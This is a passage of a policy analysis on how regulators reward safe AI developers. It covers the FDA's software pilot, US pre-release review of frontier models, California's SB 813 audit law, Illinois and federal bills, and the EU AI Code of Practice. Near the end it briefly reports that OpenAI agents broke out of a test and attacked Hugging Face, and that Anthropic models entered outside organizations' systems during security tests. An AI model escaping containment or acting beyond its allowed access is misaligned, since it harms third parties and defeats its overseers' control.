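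The pilot attracted too few products, partly because it could use only De Novo, the approval route for new types of device that pose a low or moderate risk. The FDA did not report how often the two methods agreed, but even agreement on all nine products would have proved little, because a method that gets a quarter of products wrong still has about a 7.5 percent chance of getting nine in a row right. The test also needed some products that did not deserve approval, because a method that approved everything would have had a perfect score if all nine had deserved it.

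### What the senators asked and what the FDA found

In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA, questioning its legal authority for the program and asking how it would keep unsafe products off the market. They wrote again a year later.

The worries about the law were justified. When the FDA approves a device through De Novo, it sets rules for that whole type of device, so any special terms for a pilot company's product would also have applied to later, similar products from companies the agency had never appraised. The agency also could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. In 2022 it conceded that the plan was not practical under its current powers. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, an expert who had warned of this early on felt vindicated.

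The findings on safety also partly supported the skeptics. The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace product-level reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The agency was not yet ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought appraisals could save time, because much of an application describes how the company works and applies to its other products too. Reviewers could read that material once and concentrate on each product.

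### Why a good company still needs a product check

Suppose 10 percent of ordinary companies' products have a serious fault, compared with 2 percent of certified companies' products, and a review catches 80 percent of the faults. If only the ordinary companies' products are reviewed, 2 percent of each group's products reach the market with a fault, so the exemption cancels the benefit of the certified companies' better work. A review would have cut their rate to 0.4 percent. If a certified company also has ten times as many customers as an ordinary one, its faults will harm far more people.

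The 2 percent is an average for products the company has already made, so it may not apply to a new kind of product. A company that makes excellent sleep trackers may know little about calculating insulin doses. Companies also change. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, before the pilot ended, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Frontier models make this problem worse, because a developer cannot be sure what a model can do before training and testing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace. An appraisal of the company a year earlier could not have measured that ability, though it might have predicted Anthropic's decision to give the model only to a small group of companies (Gold and Holmes 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). A regulator needs information about both the company and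 the model, because careful testing makes a company more likely to find a danger but does not reduce the danger itself.

### Government review of AI models in late 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that tests AI models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it voluntarily since the Biden administration. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

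President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short.

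On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw both from public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

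Officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open-source models, which anyone can download. If so, it leaves out the models that developers cannot take back after release.

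A separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on the companies to police themselves. Six companies signed it in September. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones do not include government approval of new models.

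### Is the government regularly blocking releases?

In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed in the summary of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The summary cites no evidence for this claim.

ARI was right about the criteria. The commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the action against Anthropic as arbitrary, based on no formal testing or agreed threshold. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's letter "standardless". The framework might have supplied some standards since then, but nobody outside the process can check them.

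"Regularly" is harder to support, because the public evidence shows only occasional intervention. The best-documented cases are the 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models, which were already in use. OpenAI also agreed to its delay, although it had just seen what happened to a rival. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the episode as a sign of an industry-wide policy. There may have been other delays, since a company that agrees privately to wait has little reason to announce it.

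The legal position resembles the FDA's. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from an existing or new statute. For Anthropic's models, the administration used export-control law, which Congress did not write for this purpose.

### What happens when the government misses its deadline

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. Under the plan, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI did not finish within a period set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

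Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this requirement is weakest when CAISI has the most models to evaluate. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month, and three developers submit models in the same week with a 30-day deadline. One model could then go on sale without a complete evaluation. A developer that expected bad findings would have reason to submit when its rivals did. It could also answer CAISI's questions slowly, since OpenAI's proposal does not say that the 30-day count would pause while CAISI waited for information.

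There is still a good case for a deadline. Without one, an agency could block a model by doing nothing, or delay one company to favor another. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also expects CAISI to struggle more with hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay better, than with paying for computing, since a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year.

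Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days after OpenAI. Khan compares it to federal aviation testing because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for safeguards against political favoritism, according to Rozenshtein. ARI's plan would let officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Like OpenAI's deadline, this puts the burden of acting quickly on the government, but a judge would then examine the evidence.

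### The value of a fast lane

Neither the executive order nor OpenAI's plan offers a faster review to developers with better safety records. The order sets the same 30-day maximum for every participant, and under OpenAI's plan, the need for re-evaluation would depend on the model, not the developer's record. The classified framework might contain such a reward, but developers that have not seen the framework cannot try to earn it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

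Companies care about the speed of review. One draft of the order allowed a review of up to 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14, according to Gold and Holmes. The value of a faster review depends on how long rivals have to wait. Suppose developer A finishes a model 20 days before developer B finishes a better one, and having the best model on the market is worth an extra $20 million a day.

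| Review time for A | Review time for B | Time A leads the market | Value of the lead to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 20 days | $400 million |
| 14 days | 30 days | 36 days | $720 million |
| 30 days | 14 days | 4 days | $80 million |

If both companies wait 30 days, A keeps its 20-day lead, although a foreign rival that skips the review could gain on both. A fast lane for only one of them matters much more than a shared wait. Where leads last weeks, a 16-day difference could largely decide which company is ahead, which makes the fast lane a far larger reward than Performance Track's relaxed rules.

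A fast lane this valuable would also tempt companies to fake good performance, and the shorter review would make them harder to catch.

The FDA's findings suggest a safer way to save time. Suppose an agency spends 10 days of a 30-day review on the developer's security and procedures and 20 days testing the model. If it had recently appraised the developer, it could skip the first part and keep all 20 days of testing. A developer could also earn an earlier decision by accepting extra government tests of unfinished versions during training. The agency would still have to test the final model, because further training can change its behavior, but it would know better where to look.

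The agency could deny faster review to any developer that concealed a test result. In the example, returning from a 14-day review to a 30-day one would cost developer A $320 million on its next model, so losing the reward could deter deception even without a fine.

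## Legal protection for certified or transparent AI developers: California, Illinois and Congress

Unlike faster approval, protection from lawsuits can reward developers without a permit system, because people harmed by an AI product can already sue. In spring 2025, California lawmakers considered a bill, SB 813, that would have given full immunity to AI products certified by a private body. It became law in September 2026 without the immunity, and an audit now gives a developer only evidence to show a court. Bills in Illinois and Congress offered protection to developers that publish information about their models.

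### Certification in exchange for protection

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages property, and the victim can sue for compensation. Usually the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers should be able to earn protection from some of these claims:

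1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards, and once a year it audits the developers that have chosen to join.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. A developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdraws the certificate for breaking the standards.
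5. The commission reviews the private bodies periodically and can revoke the license of one that ignored violations.

For example, a thief might use a certified model to break into a hospital's bank account. The hospital could sue the thief but not the developer, unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. If the model had escaped from the developer's own tests and emptied the account by itself, the hospital could sue the developer as usual. The protection also leaves civil-rights and consumer-protection laws in force.

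The standards are meant to demand more care than negligence law does, so the safe harbor is a reward for exceeding a legal minimum.

### The argument against relying on lawsuits

Ball points out that tort law already governs AI by default. If legislatures do nothing, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real safety standards, based on whichever cases reach them. Most tort claims are settled or dismissed before then. He also recalls the 1980s, when unpredictable liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggling to buy insurance. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

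His main argument concerns technologies that people use for almost everything. A telephone company is not liable when a swindler uses its lines. A power company may be liable if a badly maintained cable starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Liability for negligence depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Since intelligence plays a part in everything people do, a court could find almost any misuse of AI foreseeable.

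Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese start-up Monica AI, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects someone harmed by such a product would sue Anthropic, the easiest target, even if Monica was more to blame. Developers of open models would face a further disadvantage because a court could always compare them with companies that control access to their models and can therefore take stronger precautions.

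The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a telephone company can seldom recognize a fraudulent call, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Liability for misuse gives developers a reason to do these tasks well. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas an AI developer could stay out of his system altogether.

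He sees that choice as a market test of certification against lawsuits. But a developer will choose whichever system costs it less, so its choice does not show which one prevents more harm.

### Would developers choose the easiest certifier?

Ball wants several private bodies to compete so that they keep their costs down and try new methods, including using AI to monitor developers. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that certifiers would have an incentive to lower their standards to attract clients.

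Ball replies that a lenient certifier would put all its clients at risk. If one client's model caused major harm because the certifier had been careless, the commission could revoke the certifier's license, and all its clients would lose their protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

Whether the risk of losing legal protection would deter a developer from choosing a lenient certifier depends on the savings, the size of the loss and the chance of revocation. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and new audits. If the commission has a 5 percent chance of revoking the certifier's license in any year, the expected loss is only $2.5 million a year, so the developer should choose the lenient certifier. A stricter certifier would be the better choice only if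 the chance exceeded 20 percent.

The commission may also be reluctant to revoke a license if that would take protection from companies that did nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The pyramid of sanctions has milder steps for this reason. A commission could fine a careless certifier, or make it deposit money that it would lose if it ignored violations.

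Certifiers will need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people will own shares in the companies they assess. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, limiting the proportion of staff from the industry and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards.

### Who pays when a certified model does harm

A safe harbor can leave victims with nothing. Ball says that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. The federal vaccine injury compensation program delivers an estimated 85 percent to victims. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but Ball's proposal does not include one. If the hospital in the example lost $10 million and won its case against the developer, it might keep about $5 million. Under the safe harbor, it would get nothing unless someone caught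 the thief and recovered the money. A legislature could address this by requiring certified developers to pay into a shared fund, as nuclear plant owners do.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee was also concerned about incentives. Its analysis predicted that developers would take a "check-the-box" approach, doing what the certificate required and little more. Ball counters that certifiers can demand precautions before anyone is harmed, and that a quasi-official certificate could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine because they need corporate customers to trust them.

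His answer is convincing for precautions the certifier knows about. But a developer often finds a new danger before the certifier does. Suppose an extra test costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

- A developer that would have to pay for the accident saves $2.5 million a year on average by running the test, so it runs it.
- A developer with full immunity saves nothing and has no financial reason to run it.
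- If the protection only halved the victims' chances of winning, the test would save the developer $1.25 million, which is still more than it costs.

Ball accepts that a legislature could choose weaker protection. It could limit the safe harbor to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Or it could give certified developers a rebuttable presumption that they took reasonable care, though he expects some companies would then decline to join.

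Liability can also make companies less careful. A developer that investigates an unlikely danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, so its lawyers may advise against looking. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw a similar problem with immunity that a company could lose only through intentional misconduct. A business using a certified product would have reason not to examine it closely, so that nobody could later show that the business had meant to cause harm. A narrower rule could keep a company's voluntary safety tests out of court while leaving it liable for the harm.

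### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with an AI certification plan, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow there, but wrote that the views in his paper were his own.

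Under the March text, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If an AI product was certified by one of them when the harm occurred, plaintiffs could win a claim for personal injury or property damage only by proving intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It was broader than the safe harbor in Ball's paper because it covered faults in the product as well as misuse by others. It also protected reckless developers and the businesses that used their products.

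The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the shield, arguing that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad. Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked McNerney to remove the shield. They noted that it would apply even if the attorney general had begun acting against the certifier.

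The developers' own trade associations were not satisfied either, even though the proposal offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and both it and the technology association TechNet wanted companies to have more say in the certifying bodies.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that certification could arguably be its own reward, since it would help developers gain the trust of customers and government buyers. Before the committee approved the bill on April 29, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. He also agreed to let the attorney general set rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

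The new text of May 1 protected only developers. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence if the court found that the evidence contradicted it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could make court cases longer and more complex, and that choosing certifiers could be expensive for the attorney general. The committee held the bill back on May 23, and the bill made no progress for the rest of the year.

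McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) quotes TechNet's objection that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The objection was fair, because the presumption had been the main reason for a developer to pay for certification.

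In June McNerney added two standards to the bill, which brought it closer to the pyramid of supports. The commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for AI systems that substantially exceeded it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the change because it would give "developers who exceed the minimum a credible way to show it". TechNet did not want California to have its own definition of exceeding the law while Ohio and Connecticut were working on different plans. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand every industry that uses AI.

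On July 1 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the clause that now governs lawsuits. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The committee attributed the clause to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. The clause closely matches what the Consumer Attorneys had argued a year earlier, but it also confirms in writing that an audit can count in developers' favor.

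The advanced standard lasted about ten weeks before McNerney's amendments of August 24 deleted it, along with the minimum standard and the commission. The amendments gave the remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency and added a clause confirming that no developer has to undergo an audit. These changes met several of the objections from TechNet and the Chamber. BSA, another software association, still thought lawmakers should first decide where independent verification was necessary.

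The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and no senator voted against the final text, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

### A fatal crash under three versions

The California Senate Judiciary Committee tested the original bill with a hypothetical accident. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's family sues both the company and the software's developer.

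| Version | Claim against the car company | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fails unless the company intended the harm | Fails unless the developer intended the harm |
| May 2025 | Ordinary negligence claim | The court presumes reasonable care until the family produces evidence against it |
| Signed in September 2026 | Ordinary negligence claim, with any qualifying audit as evidence | Ordinary negligence claim, with any qualifying audit as evidence |

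Under the March version, the family would lose even though it could prove the car company knew of the danger. The certifier might lose its designation, but neither that nor revoking the certificate after the crash would help the family, because the defense depended on whether the software had a certificate at the time of the crash.

Under the May version, the family could sue the car company as if the certificate did not exist. The family would need evidence of carelessness against the developer, such as a message showing that managers released the software after it failed a braking test. But it already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. If, as the wording suggests, the presumption disappeared once the family produced such a message, it would have given the developer little protection. It would mainly have blocked claims by families with no evidence, who would probably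 have lost anyway.

Under the final law, a jury could consider the audit and the message together. The audit would help the developer if it had examined the braking system thoroughly, but it would help the family if it had recorded the fault. American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules similarly, as evidence of care but not proof, so the clause confirms ordinary practice more than it creates a new reward.

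Ball's proposal would not have applied to this crash, because it excludes self-driving cars and the family's complaint concerns faulty software rather than misuse by a customer.

### What California's law offers developers

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for auditors to qualify as IVOs. It must also state prominently on its website that publishing these criteria does not mean California endorses any AI system. A developer will be able to advertise that a state-designated auditor examined its model, but not that the state considers the model safe.

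The audit may reveal less than that advertisement suggests. Until August 26, the bill defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met the minimum safety and reliability requirements of state law. An amendment that day changed this to a check on the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law. Like the FDA's appraisals of software companies, such an audit cannot show whether a particular product is safe.

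An IVO can charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. This prevents companies from paying more for a favorable result, but an auditor that writes a harsh report may still lose the next contract. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a possible remedy from Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework. Governments could pay for evaluations, or arrange for developers to fund them jointly, so that no evaluator depends on a single company.

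The public will also learn less than it would have under the 2025 bill, which required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments each year and to disclose whether developers had made the changes they demanded. IVOs have to report only their methods, changes in their funding or governance, and updates to their applications, so nobody will be able to tell from these reports whether audited developers have become safer.

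The modest law has an advantage over the original because victims keep the right to sue if an IVO makes a mistake. California can find out whether it can choose competent auditors before it attaches a valuable reward to their opinion.

### Protection for disclosure

Two other bills would have rewarded developers for publishing information, without asking a certifier to judge their work.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would have protected their developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to address the most serious risks while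 avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic opposed it because it would have freed developers from accountability in return for transparency.

The Illinois bill reversed one of Ball's suggested limits. He would let a legislature reduce or remove the protection when damage exceeds a threshold, so that developers remain responsible for the worst accidents. The bill protected developers only in those accidents. A company whose model caused $900 million in damage could have faced an ordinary lawsuit, while one whose model caused $1.1 billion could have been immune.

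Huge losses arguably warrant different treatment. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability of $100 billion deters a company worth $10 billion no more than liability of $10 billion does. Very large claims are also hard to insure. But these are reasons to cap damages or require a shared insurance fund. Under a $1 billion cap, a developer would still have strong reasons to prevent a disaster.

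Publication is also a weak condition for so much protection. A developer could honestly report that its safeguards were poor and still qualify, as long as it was not reckless. Writing the report would cost much less than fixing the safeguards. Disclosure helps outsiders find weaknesses and press for improvements, but that pressure is weaker when victims cannot sue.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in Congress in June 2025, was narrower. It would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes a model's testing and known limitations, and the specification for how the model should behave. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

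If an AI system missed a tumor on a scan, for example, the patient could not sue the developer but could still sue the doctor for negligence. The bill leaves more victims with someone to sue than the first version of SB 813 did. It also puts responsibility on a person who can check the result, which makes sense if the published information is specific enough. A doctor can act on a warning that a system misses 8 percent of small tumors, but not on a general statement that it may make mistakes.

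The risk is that doctors will have to pay for faults they could not have detected, or that patients will get nothing because the doctor behaved reasonably. The developer could correct the fault for every hospital at once, but would have less reason to. Congress has not passed the RISE Act, which will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Making audits a duty

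In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which has since become law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as largely similar to California's SB 53, but it also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the law, including its requirement to follow their own published safety frameworks.

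The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. In its report, the auditor must describe any significant departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. The committee's description mentions no immunity in return.

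OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Their support weakens the claim that large developers will accept outside audits only in exchange for legal protection, though they may have preferred an audit requirement to something stricter. A mandatory audit also avoids the selection effect that made OSHA's and the EPA's programs hard to evaluate, because careless developers cannot opt out. But the audit checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A good certifier would apply its own standards.

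An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but lawmakers removed the provision before the bill passed. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had told the legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and too few resources for complex audits. SB 813 could help create the auditing profession that such a mandate would require.

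A federal mandate is also under discussion. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes it, CAISI, the federal testing center, would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVOs would see unredacted records and judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. The center could then refer violations to the attorney general. The draft uses California's name for its auditors but makes them part of enforcement instead of an optional service.

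### Keeping developers fully liable

Some advocacy groups oppose any use of legal protection as a reward. ARI wants federal safety rules that would give developers no immunity for complying. Regulators cannot anticipate every danger, especially in a new kind of model, and lawsuits would still give developers a reason to address dangers the rules had missed.

ARI's approach would leave much of Ball's complaint unanswered. A developer that followed every federal rule could still lose a lawsuit if the jury disagreed with the regulator, and it could not know in advance how much care was enough. But that uncertainty also encourages developers to do more than the minimum, which is what a pyramid of supports is meant to achieve.

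The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has proposed a model bill based on strict liability, under which a developer has to pay for the harm the law covers even if it was careful. Victims do not have to prove negligence, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. The developer also has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, whether or not a regulator or certifier has thought of it.

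The arguments against strict liability are strongest for misuse and for open models. A company that released a model with reasonable safeguards might have to pay for crimes committed by strangers who had removed those safeguards. It might respond by keeping useful models private. Strict liability also cannot make a company pay more than it is worth, so the most catastrophic harms would still need insurance or direct regulation.

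A legislature could combine strict liability with certification by making developers strictly liable for serious harms, but liable only for negligence if they passed a demanding independent audit. In the example of the $1 million test, a certified developer would still have reason to run the test, because a court could find it negligent for skipping such a cheap precaution. Victims of negligence could still recover damages, unlike under the original SB 813. Certified developers would be protected from claims over harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, so victims of such harm would need a compensation fund.

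## The EU Code of Practice: lighter supervision for companies that sign

The European Union offers a milder reward than protection from lawsuits. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, and those that sign a voluntary Code of Practice can expect lighter supervision. Signatories must still meet all of these duties. According to the European Commission, the code adds no requirements beyond those in the Act, so companies earn the reward for how they comply rather than for exceeding the law.

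### How the code relates to the law

The Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

Many of these duties are broad. For example, the Act requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list the tests it should run. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose thirteen independent experts to write the code, which supplies the detail. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

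The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication*, calls this a "presumption of compliance", which goes further than the Commission does. Signatories still have to follow the code, and the AI Office can check whether they do. Unlike the American safe harbors, the code doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits.

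### What a signature earns

A company signs the code by having a senior executive complete a form and email it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline for signing, and a company can withdraw at any time. An AI developer can join by promising to follow the code, without the kind of inspection that OSHA makes before it admits a workplace.

| | Companies that sign | Companies that do not |
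|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follow the code | Find other adequate means, report them to the AI Office and explain why they are enough |
| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether they follow the code | May receive more requests for information and for access to test their models |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | Good-faith treatment if they had not yet carried out every commitment | No such assurance |
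| Fines | Commitments under the code may reduce the amount | No credit for the code |

The Commission suggests that non-signatories explain how they comply by submitting a "gap analysis" that compares their own measures with those in the code. A company that rejects the code may still have to go through it point by point. The Commission says it asks these companies extra questions because it knows less about how they comply. It also warns that the questions may continue throughout a model's life, including when the company modifies it. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits for that chapter only.

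The good-faith treatment is harder to value. In its main Q&A on the code, the European Commission said it would not reproach new signatories for violating the Act if they needed time to fully carry out their commitments, but its FAQ on signing said only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken those commitments. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned of a "two-tier system" in which signatories had a year's protection and everyone else faced immediate legal risk. The difference was small, because the Commission could not fine any developer under these rules until August 2, 2026. A signatory mainly gained some reassurance that the Commission would not later hold its conduct during that first year against it.

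Whether signing the code would reduce a fine is also uncertain. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that following a code "may be a mitigating factor in fines". The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine, but does not fix a discount. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, and a hypothetical 10 percent reduction would save it €60 million. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to any reduction.

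### A shortcut for models that add no risk

The safety chapter offers signatories another reward. They can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons.

The developer first needs a reference model. It must have good reason to consider that model's risk acceptable, and it must know enough about the model's design and safeguards to make a fair comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

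- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's safeguards or the tools it can use, that would increase the risk.

If the model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give outside researchers free access afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly safety report update that the code expects for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

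Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that scores 55 on a test of hacking ability. It could use the shortcut for a smaller, cheaper version that scores 40, but not for a more capable successor that scores 70, even if it had doubled its spending on safeguards. The shortcut therefore applies mostly to less capable models and gives a developer little reason to make its most capable model safer.

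It is still a sensible way to save work. The FDA's software pilot showed that reviewers could avoid rereading what they already knew about a company but still needed to look at the product. Here too, the developer has to test the new model before skipping anything. The weakness is that the developer chooses the reference model and runs the comparison itself, and a benchmark may miss a new ability that an outside evaluator would have found.

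### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Some signed with reservations, including Google, which said the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and worried about having to reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

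Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The company called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

On July 18, 2025, Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The Commission denies this. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

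### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on August 2, 2026. Until then it had relied on technical discussions with companies, which it planned to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It would hold its formal powers in reserve, as the pyramid of sanctions recommends.

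Two incidents in July had made the new powers more urgent. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

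The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on August 26. One group of questions covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring models after release, and a second group covered copyright and training data.

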